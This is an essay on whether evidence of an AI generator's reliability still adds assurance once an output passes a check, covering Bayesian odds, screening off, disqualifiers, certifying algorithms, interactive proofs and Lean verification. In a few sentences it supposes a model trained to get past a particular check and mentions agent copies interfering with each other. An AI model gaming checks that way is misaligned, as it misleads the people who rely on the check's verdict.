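# Does evidence of an AI system's reliability add assurance once its outputs can be checked directly?

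## What it means to trust a process and to check an output

Anyone who relies on an AI system's work can gain confidence in it in two ways. They can examine the process behind it, by looking at how developers trained the model, how well it did on tests, and how often its earlier work turned out right. They can also check the work itself. Similarly, a publisher can ask for a translator's references or pay a second translator to go through the text. It is less clear how much the references still add to the publisher's confidence once the second translator has finished, and the same question arises for programs, proofs and predictions that come from AI.

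Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs. In May 2026 he used Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Claude translated the original 535,496 lines in 11 days, a job that Sumner estimated would take a small team of engineers a full year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives several reasons for accepting over a million lines of new code, including a test suite with a million assertions (single claims about what the program should do in a given situation) and reviews in which other copies of Claude looked for mistakes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral witness. If Claude had already translated a hundred other programs without a serious fault, should that make any difference to someone who has just watched the new Bun pass its tests?

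A more extreme case is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20, 2026. He found it with Claude's help, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical argument. It is far too long for any human to check, as Alpöge says in the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Readers can't rely on his understanding of the subject instead, since Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he has yet to master much of the mathematics around the argument. A day after the release, the communities around Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, declared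 "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent checking programs had accepted it. Should anyone's confidence in the proof change on learning that Claude had proved other hard theorems before, or that most of its earlier attempts had failed?

For the forecast, an invented case will do. On Monday an AI model predicts that a river will flood a certain town on Thursday. The direct check could hardly be easier, since somebody only has to look at the river on Thursday, but the residents must decide about sandbags before then. On Wednesday the model's record on past floods may be the best evidence they have. On Friday, with the streets either wet or dry, what does the record still add about this particular forecast? (Had the model given a 70 percent chance of a flood, Friday's evidence would settle less. Either outcome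 is compatible with 70 percent, and it takes a long run of such forecasts to find out whether about seven in ten come true.)

### Generators, process evidence and output checks

A *generator* is the AI model that produced an output, together with its prompts and tools. The definition includes prompts and tools because they can greatly change the quality of the work. Sumner's generator was Claude inside about 50 automated workflows, with a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones, a table of how long each piece of memory should stay in use, and a ban on certain commands. He added the ban after several copies of Claude had interfered with each other. When something went wrong, he changed the workflow and had it redo the faulty lines. A good record for Claude with a one-line prompt would be the record of a different generator.

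*Process evidence* is evidence about the system that produced an output rather than about the output itself. An *output check* is a test of whether a particular output is correct.

The line between trusting a process and checking an output depends on what a person counts as part of the generator. In Sumner's workflows, one copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for bugs. The reviewers saw only the changes and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Each review was an output check for Sumner, but knowing about the reviews is process evidence for somebody who downloads the finished program, because they are part of how it was made.

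The kinds of process evidence differ in what a user can learn from them. One kind is facts about the *training method*, such as what data the developers collected, how they cleaned it and what they rewarded the model for. These facts can suggest which mistakes to expect, but a user can't work out an error rate from them alone.

To get *held-out test results*, developers keep some problems out of the training data and count how many of them the model gets right. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) describes the medical version, in which researchers compare an algorithm's prediction of a disease's course with clinical data from earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. The result gives a fair idea of how the algorithm will do on new patients, as long as they resemble the earlier ones.

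A *past record* covers what happened to the generator's outputs in actual use. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers from one of its models. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, reports that about 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, and that three of the others had been retracted by mid-November because of a sign error. The count of three reflects only errors that somebody had found within a few weeks, and it doesn't show how hard anyone had searched, so the record may be worse than it appears. A past record is a tally of earlier output checks and shares their weaknesses. The same is true of a held-out test, because someone had to mark the answers.

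Finally, there is *inspection of internals*, which Durán discusses as transparency. One of his examples is LIME, a method for finding which features of a case drove a program's verdict. If a program concludes that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted in favour and the absence of fatigue against. This explains how the program reached a single prediction, but it doesn't check the output. That would require testing the patient for flu, for example with a swab.

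### Reliability, and evidence of reliability

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief is justified when the process that caused it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. This view is called *process reliabilism*. Perception, memory and good reasoning count as reliable, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. A reliable process can still make mistakes, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman was writing about human minds and, with some hesitation, counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process. Durán extends the idea to machines under the name *computational reliabilism*.

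A process can be reliable even if no one has evidence that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) retells the standard example, which comes from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. A man named Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence that he has it or that such a power is even possible. One day it gives him the belief that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying images or sounds. BonJour concludes that Norman is not justified in believing this, even though the process that produced the belief is perfectly reliable.

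Goldman had already considered a similar case. Jones has accurate memories of being seven years old. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and later developed pseudo-memories of the period, but he goes on believing his memories. Goldman agreed that Jones is not justified and amended the theory accordingly. Under the amended theory, a belief from a reliable source is not justified if the believer had another reliable way of thinking available, such as taking proper account of the parents' testimony, that would have led him to give the belief up.

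AI models can be in Norman's position or in Jones's. A model may be right 99 times in 100 although nobody has ever tested it, and another equally good model may have a bad reputation because somebody marked its test wrongly. Weak models also sometimes score well because the test questions were in their training data. Besides an output check, a user therefore has only evidence of the model's reliability, which can mislead in any of these ways.

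### Putting numbers on a check

Checking is also a process, and it can go wrong. A little notation distinguishes the generator's errors from errors in the check.

The *base accuracy*, $p$, is the probability, estimated from process evidence before any check, that an output is correct. The *true-pass rate*, $s$, is the probability that a correct output passes the check. The *false-pass rate*, $f$, is the probability that a wrong output passes.

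Both kinds of checking error are easy to find in software. A test that demands one exact wording of an error message will fail a good program that words the message differently, which lowers $s$ below 1. For $f$, Sumner shows three bugs that the reviewing copies of Claude caught in code that the Rust compiler had accepted. In one, the program handed a piece of memory to another component to close later and then released the memory itself, so the other component would use the freed memory and release it a second time. Anyone who used successful compilation to check that the code worked would have passed it.

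Doctors use the same quantities under other names. In the screening example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), the prevalence of a disease corresponds to $p$. A test's sensitivity, the share of sick patients who test positive, corresponds to $s$, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative, corresponds to $1-f$.

Bayes' theorem combines the three numbers. Among all outputs, a share $ps$ are correct and pass, and a share $(1-p)f$ are wrong and pass. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an output which has passed is correct:

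$$\text{odds after a pass} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75 percent. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds before the check. The fraction $s/f$, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is how many times as likely a correct output is to pass as a wrong one.

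Suppose that half of a generator's outputs are correct, and that the check passes 95 percent of correct outputs and 5 percent of wrong ones, so $p = 0.5$, $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$. Before the check, the odds that an output is correct are 1 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.95/0.05 = 19, which makes them 19 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. Counting gives the same answer. Of 500 correct outputs, 475 pass, and of 500 wrong ones, 25 pass, so 475 of the 500 outputs that pass are correct. A fail multiplies the odds by $(1-s)/(1-f)$, here 1/19, and the probability falls to 5 percent.

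The true-pass rate and the answer both happen to be 95 percent because the odds started out even and the check errs equally often in both directions. In general, the chance that a correct output passes is different from the chance that a passing output is correct, and people often confuse the two.

Finding the right value of $p$ is harder than applying the formula. Goldman recognized the difficulty in his own theory, since one can describe a process broadly or narrowly, and its reliability changes with the description. For the new Bun, $p$ might be the share of all Claude's programs that work, the share of its translations from Zig to Rust that work, or the share of translations that Sumner's workflows get right. The narrowest description covers a single run, whose success rate can only be 0 or 100 percent. A description that is too broad can also mislead. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology,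 an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments and had sold well in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched, or came close to, the best diagnosis of local clinicians. The rates $s$ and $f$ need the same care, since a check that catches one generator's typical mistakes may miss another's.

### Three questions about one output

Asking whether a good track record "adds anything" combines three questions that come up at different times and may have different answers.

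Somebody who has just seen an output pass a check may want to know whether that output is correct, as mathematicians did with Alpöge's proof once the checkers had accepted it. Process evidence helps answer this question only if it changes the probability that the output is correct, given that it passed. If the probability stays the same, philosophers say that the pass screens off the process evidence.

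A company that plans to let Claude translate the rest of its software needs to know whether the next output will be correct. It cannot check those translations yet because they do not exist. The tests on Bun were output checks for Bun itself, but for the future translations they count as process evidence about Claude.

The remaining question is whether an output is worth checking at all. Checking can take a lot of work. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of Alpöge's library for themselves, and Sumner spent most of his 11 days supervising the workflows and reading their output. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how much is needed, on the harm that would follow from relying on a wrong output, and on how likely the output was to be right before the check, which is $p$ again. Mathematicians face this question with OpenAI's 722 papers, because their time is limited and they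 have to decide where to start. The Xena post describes tests that AI-generated Lean code should go through before anyone relies on it, and notes that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's theorems.

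## The argument that a direct check makes process evidence redundant

On Friday, with water in the streets, nobody in the town needs the model's past record to know that its forecast was right. Someone might take the same view of Alpöge's proof. If the checking programs have accepted it, Claude's earlier successes and failures no longer matter. The reasoning in both cases has two premises and a conclusion:

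1. Process evidence bears on an output only by making it more or less likely that the output is correct.
2. A decisive check settles whether the output is correct.
3. So after a decisive check, process evidence adds nothing about that output.

A check is *decisive* if its result leaves no doubt about the answer. Looking at the river is decisive whatever the result. Some checks are decisive only when they pass, or only when they fail. A program that accepts only correct proofs may still reject a good proof because of a typing error, so only its acceptances are decisive. In the notation for checks, a pass is decisive when $f = 0$ and a fail is decisive when $s = 1$.

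Suppose that 1,000 outputs, 300 of them from a generator with a poor record, have passed a check that no wrong output can pass. All 1,000 are correct, so learning that an output is one of the 300 gives no reason to doubt it.

The counting didn't use the premise that process evidence matters only through correctness. That premise concerns the other things a user may want to know. Someone who downloads the new Bun might wonder whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether the model has inserted something harmful that no test checks for, and facts about the model's training could bear on both. If a "correct" program must also be maintainable and harmless, passing the tests is no longer enough to show that Bun is correct. Either way, the argument makes process evidence redundant only for the properties that the check covers.

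### Screening off

Take a hypothesis $H$, some evidence $E$ that supports it, and a further fact $S$. The fact $S$ screens off $E$ from $H$ when

$$\Pr(H \mid E) > \Pr(H) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(H \mid E \wedge S) = \Pr(H \mid S).$$

The vertical bar means "given" and $\wedge$ means "and". $E$ makes $H$ more likely when it is the only evidence, but it doesn't change the probability of $H$ for someone who already knows $S$. Weatherson (2009) explains in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the idea in his work on when two correlated events have a common cause.

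Weatherson's example is a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at the scene of a crime. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there when the crime took place, the fingerprints are no further evidence of guilt.

Evidence can screen off other evidence without making the conclusion certain. Weatherson also considers an American who voted in the 2008 presidential election and comes from either Alabama or Massachusetts. Knowing which state would help a great deal in guessing whether they voted for Barack Obama. But according to polls, voters who supported abortion rights chose Obama at about the same rate in both states, a little under two to one. If we know that the voter supported abortion rights, we are still far from sure how they voted, but learning their home state doesn't help.

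For an AI output, $H$ is "this output is correct", $E$ is "its generator has a good record" and $S$ is "it passed the check". The redundancy argument amounts to the claim that $S$ screens off $E$ from $H$ when the check is decisive, meaning that once we know the output passed, its generator's record doesn't change the probability that it is correct.

### Arguments and credentials

The best-known application of screening off to questions of trust is *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Arthur hearing two surprising claims about rocks, one from Barry, a famous geologist, and one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Neither gives any reasons, and Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90 percent likely to be true and Charles's 10 percent. He then hears two surprising claims about physics.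 David supports his with a detailed argument and references, while Ernie's argument depends on several leaps of faith. Arthur again settles on 90 percent for David's claim and 10 percent for Ernie's.

So far, credentials and arguments seem to be equally strong evidence, but their effects differ when Arthur has both. If Barry and Charles go on to present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, Barry's claim is at most slightly more plausible than Charles's. If Arthur instead learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials, David's claim remains far more plausible than Ernie's.

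Yudkowsky explains the difference with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects:

$$\text{truth} \rightarrow \text{quality of the arguments} \rightarrow \text{expert's belief}$$

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts tend to believe what good arguments support. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a claim is true, but only because it is a sign that good arguments for the claim exist. Anyone who already knows how good the arguments are learns nothing more about the claim from the expert's belief.

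He illustrates the pattern with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night, ten minutes at a time. The pavement becomes slippery a minute after the sprinkler starts. If we know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 percent. Once we know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 percent, and learning that it is also night doesn't change that, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

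Yudkowsky thinks credentials always keep some value. A good expert is more likely to have come across any evidence against a claim, and a reader can't tell what a weaker expert missed from that expert's arguments alone. Judging how strong a step is may also take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than to the same statement from himself. But he adds that he once found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and there the algebra counted for more than Jaynes's standing.

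His argument also assumes that Arthur can follow the technical cases. If Arthur can't, they only sound impressive to him, and he must go back to relying on credentials.

When a person asks an AI model whether a conjecture is true and the model answers yes, its answer has the same status as the expert's belief. If the model also gives a proof that the person can follow from beginning to end, its record of right answers hardly matters any more. Alpöge's readers can't check the argument this way, because nobody can follow 17 million lines of Lean. They have only the report that several programs accepted it. If that report makes Claude's record redundant, the reason can't be that readers see for themselves how good the argument is.

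### Alice, Bob and the guru

In *Defeaters and Disqualifiers*, the philosopher Daniel Muñoz (2018) describes two ways in which good evidence can become unnecessary, and calls a fact that makes it unnecessary a *disqualifier*.

In his main example, Alice tells you that Bob has said that $p$, where $p$ could be any claim. Bob is reliable about such things and Alice is reliable about what Bob says, so you are justified in believing $p$. Then Alice shows you a letter from Bob that says that $p$. Her report no longer matters, because it supported $p$ only by indicating what Bob had said, and now you can see that for yourself. The letter is a *subsumer* because it includes all the evidence for $p$ that her report provided.

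In the other example, a guru who you are rationally certain always speaks the truth tells you that a wall is red. You look, and it looks red. But you were already sure, and if it had looked green you would have concluded that something was wrong with your eyes or the light. What you see is unnecessary here too, but this time because the guru's word has left no doubt for it to reduce. The look of the wall is still evidence about the wall itself, not just an indirect way of finding out what she said. Muñoz calls her word an *overwhelmer*.

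Neither case fits the usual account, on which evidence loses its force because of a *defeater*. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the conclusion itself. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion, as when a man tells you that his name is Fritz and you then learn that he is a pathological liar. Bob's letter does neither, since it supports $p$ and shows that Alice was telling the truth. Similarly, a program that passes its tests confirms what a good record led its user to expect. If it had failed a decisive test, the record would also have stopped mattering for that program, but in that case the failure would have been a defeater.

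Muñoz also denies that screening off evidence is the same as disqualifying it. One reason is that the definition of screening off is too broad. The fact that a generator has a good record *and* today is Tuesday screens off the fact that it has a good record, even though the record is still just as relevant, because anyone who knows the combined fact learns nothing more from being told about the record.

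His deeper reason comes from a case with two thermometers behind a curtain. One measures the temperature outside, the other copies the first one's reading, and neither is ever wrong. At first you see only the copy, which shows 100°, so you are certain that the temperature is 100°. Then the curtain opens further and you see that the original also shows 100°. You no longer need the copy, although every relevant claim had probability 1 both before and after you saw the original. If Muñoz is right, disqualification concerns what a belief rests on, and you can't always detect it from the belief's probability.

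Muñoz argues that what a belief rests on matters even if the probability is the same, because people have limited time and memory. Suppose you believe $p$ partly because of Alice, and someone credibly warns you that she can't be trusted. You will have to reconsider $p$, only to find that Bob's letter was enough all along. Similarly, suppose Claude did well on a test whose questions turned out to have been in its training data. Mathematicians whose confidence in Alpöge's proof rested partly on that test would have to reconsider the proof, while those who relied only on the checking programs could ignore the news.

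Two pieces of evidence can also make each other redundant without either being better. Muñoz mentions a newspaper that publishes the same report in print and online. A reader may rely on either version but gains nothing from having both. Similarly, running an identical test a second time on an unchanged program usually adds nothing to the first result.

Muñoz grants that his main examples are idealized. Alice's report keeps some of its value if you may have misread the letter, if Bob may have been joking, or if Alice wouldn't have passed on his claim without looking into it herself. (If *The Times* reports a story from the Associated Press, reading the agency's own text doesn't make the newspaper's version redundant, because its editors may have vetted the story.) In real life, Muñoz says, there are no gurus, and there is hardly anyone like Bob, whose words we know perfectly. Disqualification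 is therefore nearly always partial, so the evidence loses only some of its value.

### Unnecessary or irrelevant?

Another philosopher, Madison, replies in *Disqualifying ‘Disqualifiers’* that evidence can be unnecessary and still count. Suppose a runner is trying to raise £1,000 for charity. One supporter pledges £1,000, and then another pledges £1,500. The runner no longer needs the first pledge to reach the target but would be foolish to refuse it, and both pledges help. Madison thinks the same is true of Alice and Bob. Given the letter, it may be irrational to rely on Alice *instead of* Bob, but it doesn't follow that her word has stopped supporting $p$.

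However, the two pledges add up to £2,500, whereas counting both Alice's report and Bob's letter would mean counting Bob's word twice. Madison answers this objection with a dilemma. If Alice is a reliable source on what Bob says, her report has some value of its own, because you can fall back on it if you come to doubt the letter. If she isn't reliable, her report never justified believing $p$, so there was nothing for the letter to disqualify.

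I don't think this answers the objection.

 

Alice's reliability makes her report good evidence of what the letter says, but the report adds nothing for someone who is holding the letter and has no doubt about its contents. It becomes useful again if doubt returns, but Muñoz had already allowed for that. Probability also differs from money, because a charity can always use another pledge but a probability can't rise above 1. If a check has made it certain that a program is correct, an excellent record can't raise that probability further.

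In Madison's other argument, you have heard Alice and read Bob's letter, and you believe $p$ because of both. A demon then secretly cuts the connection between the letter and your belief, so that you go on believing $p$ only because of what Alice said. According to Madison, you would still know that $p$, and only Alice's testimony could be giving you that knowledge. Her testimony must therefore still be able to justify a belief, even though you have the letter. Madison thinks the look of the wall is relevant too. If the wall had looked green, the guru's word would have defeated that appearance, and the appearance wouldn't need defeating if it counted for nothing.

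These cases make it plausible that evidence can go on supporting a belief after better evidence becomes available. But the redundancy argument is about whether the evidence adds to a person's confidence, and the demon makes no difference to that. Somebody who trusted a program only because of its generator's excellent record might well be justified, even if a decisive test result were available but unread. That gives people who have read the result no reason to become more confident when they hear about the record. The argument therefore requires only that the record leave the probability unchanged once the result is known, and doesn't depend on Muñoz's claim that the record becomes irrelevant.

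Madison's point does give users a reason to keep the generator's record. If someone later found a fault in the program that checked a proof, the pass would be weaker evidence that the proof is correct, or no evidence, and the record would matter again.

### Where a track record stands

It is tempting to think of a track record as Alice's report and a passed check as Bob's letter. The record is an indirect sign that the output is correct, and the check looks at the output itself. But the causes run in a different order. With Alice and Bob, the order is

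$$p \rightarrow \text{Bob's letter} \rightarrow \text{Alice's report}$$

and with an AI output it is

$$\text{generator's reliability} \rightarrow \text{output's correctness} \rightarrow \text{check result}.$$

The letter stands between $p$ and Alice's report, so any information the report carries about $p$ came through the letter. A check result comes after both the generator's reliability and the output's correctness, rather than between them. The generator's reliability affects whether the output is right even if nobody ever checks it.

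Correctness is in the middle of this graph, like the sprinkler between the night and the pavement. Someone who already knew whether an output was correct could therefore learn nothing more from the generator's record about how the check would turn out. But users know how the check turned out and want to know whether the output is correct. If the check sometimes passes wrong outputs, an output that passed may still be wrong, and this is less likely the more reliable the generator is. In the earlier example, a pass raised the probability that an output was correct from 50 to 95 percent. If the generator had been right nine times in ten, a pass from the same check would have raised it from 90 to about 99.4 percent.

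Doctors reason in the same way about an imperfect test for an infection. Exposure can lead to infection, and infection tends to produce a positive result. After a positive result, a doctor still has reason to ask whether the patient has been near anyone infectious, because the result is more likely to be false if the patient hasn't.

A pass therefore can't subsume a track record. It can make the record redundant only by overwhelming it, as the guru's word overwhelms the look of the wall. The sprinkler can make the time of day irrelevant while leaving a 10 percent chance that the pavement is dry. But if a pass leaves any doubt about an output, evidence about the generator's reliability can still increase or reduce that doubt. In the formula for the odds after a pass, the base accuracy $p$ drops out only when $f$ is zero, because then no wrong outputs pass.

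Other facts can subsume a track record. The record is an effect of the generator's reliability, just as the correctness of a new output is:

$$\text{past record} \leftarrow \text{reliability} \rightarrow \text{correctness} \rightarrow \text{check result}$$

If someone knew exactly how often a generator succeeds at a kind of task, they would learn nothing about the next output from another past success. People look at track records because nobody knows this rate exactly. Detailed knowledge of how the generator produced a particular output could also replace some of the evidence from a track record, because the error rate matters less to someone who can see that the generator made no error this time.

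The graph has no arrow directly from the generator to the check result. It would need one if developers had trained a model to get past a particular check, because that model's wrong outputs might then pass more often than another model's. If no wrong output could pass the check, a pass would still show that the output is correct.

### When the checker may be wrong

Perhaps no check is ever decisive for a human being, because somebody has to judge that the output has passed, and people make mistakes. Weatherson discusses a general form of this worry. A rational person concludes from some evidence that $p$. She now has the evidence, and she also knows that a rational person, namely herself, has judged that $p$. She would be counting twice if she treated these as two separate reasons.

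One solution is that evidence screens off judgements. If someone judges that $p$ only because of her evidence, the judgement gives her no further reason to believe $p$. The opposite solution is that judgements screen off evidence. Once she has judged that $p$, her only reason to believe it is that someone like her judged it, and the strength of that reason depends on how reliable she is. If that were right, nobody could ever do without process evidence. Even a mathematician who had worked through every line of a proof would have to rely on her own record as a reader of proofs.

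Weatherson rejects the view that a person's judgement about what her evidence supports screens off that evidence, so that the evidence adds no further support once she has made the judgement. He rejects it mainly because it leads to a regress. If her judgement replaces the evidence, she has to judge what that judgement supports. This new judgement then replaces the old one, and so on until she has no evidence left.

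A defender of the view could say that rational people make only judgements they would stand by after learning that they had made them. Weatherson answers with the case of someone who predicts baseball games and knows that he is slightly overconfident. After giving the home team a probability of winning, he should on reflection move it a little towards 50 percent. In Weatherson's version, he could stand by only 0, 50 or 100 percent. None of these can be right if he knows that the home team is much stronger and that stronger teams usually, but not always, win.

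Weatherson sees no good reason for the regress to stop after one step, with the first judgement replacing the evidence and nothing replacing the first judgement. If a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit, a person who has sometimes made mistakes with simple sums should still believe that it holds four pieces of fruit, because her evidence plainly entails it.

David Christensen, another philosopher, disagrees. He describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. They have been right equally often in the past, and he thinks that a friend who hears the other's answer should become about equally confident in the two. In Weatherson's version, one friend gets $42 and the other $45. The bill was $70 with a 20 percent tip, so each share is $35 plus $7, or $42. Weatherson finds it odd that someone who has done this sum correctly should stop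 believing the result.

The regress is a good reason to deny that judgements always replace evidence, but a weaker reason to ignore the chance of a slip in a long and difficult check. Weatherson himself discusses a doctor who has been awake for 36 hours and has just worked out a patient's dose. He thinks the doctor may be right to believe the dose is correct but should perhaps get it checked before prescribing it, because doctors have a duty to avoid harm.

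The chance of a slip is negligible when checking four pieces of fruit, but much larger when reviewing a million lines of code. A tired reviewer may overlook a fault and approve the program, so the false-pass rate $f$ should include the chance of such a mistake. The review is then no longer decisive, and the track record of whatever wrote the code still adds some assurance. How much it adds depends on how often the reviewer misses faults.

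## Checks that hold no matter what produced the output

Suppose someone claims that 8051 is not prime because 8051 = 83 × 97. Finding the two factors takes some searching, but anyone can multiply them in a minute. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a program full of bugs. It is a *sound check*, meaning no wrong answer can pass it, so the false-pass rate $f$ is zero. The factors are a *certificate*, extra information that comes with an answer and makes the answer easy to check.

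Only a passed check settles whether 8051 is prime. If the proposed factors had been 83 and 98, their product would not have been 8051, but 8051 would still not be prime.

### Answers that come with a certificate

A *certifying algorithm* is a program that supplies a certificate with every answer. *Certifying algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and colleagues, 2011) sets out the theory, and one of its examples amounts to a seating problem. A host has two tables and a list of pairs of guests who can't stand each other, and wants to know whether any seating plan keeps every pair apart. If the program answers yes, its certificate is the plan, and the host can confirm that the two guests in each pair sit at different tables.

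A "no" answer is harder to check, since the host can't try every seating plan. But whenever the task is impossible, the list contains a ring with an odd number of guests, in which each guest dislikes the next and the last dislikes the first. The program can give this ring as its certificate. In a ring of five, if the first guest sits at table A, the second must sit at B, the third at A, the fourth at B and the fifth at A, which puts the fifth guest at the same table as the first, whom the fifth dislikes.

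McConnell and colleagues learned the value of certificates from experience. An early program in LEDA, a software library that two of them developed, tested whether a network can be drawn on a flat page without lines crossing. For some networks it wrongly answered no, and users had little reason to trust a no except LEDA's reputation. A later version gave a drawing with every yes and, with every no, a part of the network that cannot be drawn that way.

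### Questioning the program

Many programs give no certificates. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan showed that a user can sometimes check an answer by running the same program on other inputs.

Suppose a program is given two airline route maps without city names and reports that they show different networks, meaning that no matching of the cities makes the routes agree. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the maps, redraws it with the cities shuffled, and asks the program whether the new drawing matches the first map. If the networks are different, the drawing matches only one map, and a correct program will identify which. If they are the same, the drawing matches both maps equally well, so it gives the program no information about the coin toss, and the program's answer will disagree with the toss half the time.

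A false claim therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and twenty rounds with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. The twenty-round figure is $f$ for this check, and it holds for every program, including one designed to deceive.

Process evidence still has an effect here, but asking more questions can easily make up for a poor record. Suppose one program is right about such claims once in 1,000 times and another 999 times in 1,000. After twenty rounds, the odds that the claim is true are about 1,050 to 1 for the first program and about a billion to 1 for the second. Another twenty rounds would raise the first program's odds to about a billion to 1 as well, which offsets the difference between their records.

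The same test is a standard example of an *interactive proof*, in which a *verifier* with limited computing power questions a more powerful *prover*. Such a system must have *completeness*, which means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also have *soundness*, which means that no prover, whatever its methods, can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability.

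Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to AI in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. A model's accuracy is an average over many inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that the answer for any particular input is correct. They therefore trained a *self-proving model*, which has to prove to a fixed verifier that its answer is correct. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, which the model can support with the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

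*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two parts of the guarantee. Soundness must hold against every prover, but the model's success in convincing the verifier is an average over a range of inputs. Better training means that more answers pass, but it doesn't affect whether an answer that has passed is right.

All this depends on someone being able to design the verifier, and self-proving models rely on verifiers that people wrote by hand, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out. Some verifiers also offer only *computational soundness*, which covers provers with realistic computing resources. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes this from the stronger kind, which covers provers with unlimited computing power. With computational soundness, a user does need to know one thing about the generator, that its computing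 power is within realistic limits.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula proposed a way to safely run programs from strangers. The owner of a computer sets a safety policy, such as letting a program read only certain parts of the memory. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy. The owner's software works out from the program itself what the proof has to show, then checks the proof step by step, so the owner doesn't need to know who the supplier is. If someone tampers with the program, either the proof no longer fits and the check fails, or the altered program still obeys the policy.

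A *proof assistant* such as Lean applies the same principle to mathematics. A person or an AI model states a theorem in Lean's language and writes a proof, usually with the help of *tactics*, small programs that fill in routine steps. Lean expands the proof into elementary inferences, and a program called the *kernel* checks each one against the rules of Lean's logic. Nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that a faulty tactic produces, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. The kernel also rejects an invalid proof written entirely by an AI model.

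Lean can also use untrusted software. *count-catcher* (2026) presents a tool for counting the ways to make a logical formula true. An outside program does the counting and writes a certificate, which the tool checks. The theorem behind the tool covers every possible certificate, so the certificate can come from any source.

*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) proves a theorem with Lean and notes that the proof's correctness doesn't depend on how its Lean code was written, which is the redundancy argument in practice. The paper also lists what readers must still trust: Lean's kernel, two published results that the proof assumes, the part of Lean that ran 25 large calculations outside the kernel, and the formal statement of the theorem. If the generator helped produce any of these, evidence about it can become relevant again.

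### What the specification leaves out

A check can only be sound relative to a specification. Suppose someone tests a sorting program by confirming that each item in its output comes before the next in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list passes every time. The result is correct, because an empty list contains nothing out of order, but the user wanted their own list sorted. The check must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. The factoring example has a similar problem, since 8051 = 1 × 8051 is also a correct multiplication. That check must also require both factors to be larger than 1, or even prime numbers will pass as composite.

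Evidence about how an output was produced adds assurance when a check doesn't fully test what the user wanted. If a careful programmer's code passes the weak sorting test, it almost certainly sorts. Passing is much weaker evidence of that when the code came from an automatic search for anything that passes.

An engineer, Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, builds this distinction into a framework for deciding where AI may take part in safety-critical work. Tan separates *verifier soundness*, which means that whatever the checker accepts meets the written specification, from *fidelity*, which is how well the specification captures what the engineers need. For an AI output $o$ made from an input $i$, the guarantee that a sound checker provides is

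$$\text{the checker accepts } o \;\Rightarrow\; \hat{S}(i,o),$$

where $\hat{S}(i,o)$ means that the output satisfies the approved specification. This holds for every valid input and every output, and the generator's reliability doesn't appear in it. But the real requirement, which Tan calls $R$ and which may exist only in ordinary language, doesn't appear in it either.

Tan contrasts this with checks that can only estimate whether an output is correct. In the simplest case, engineers would need 299 accepted outputs with no errors to be 95 percent confident that at most one in 100 accepted outputs is wrong. For one in 1,000, they would need 2,995. This guarantee covers only one version of the generator and one population of tasks, so the engineers have to start again after a material change in either. A sound check still holds after a company updates its AI model.

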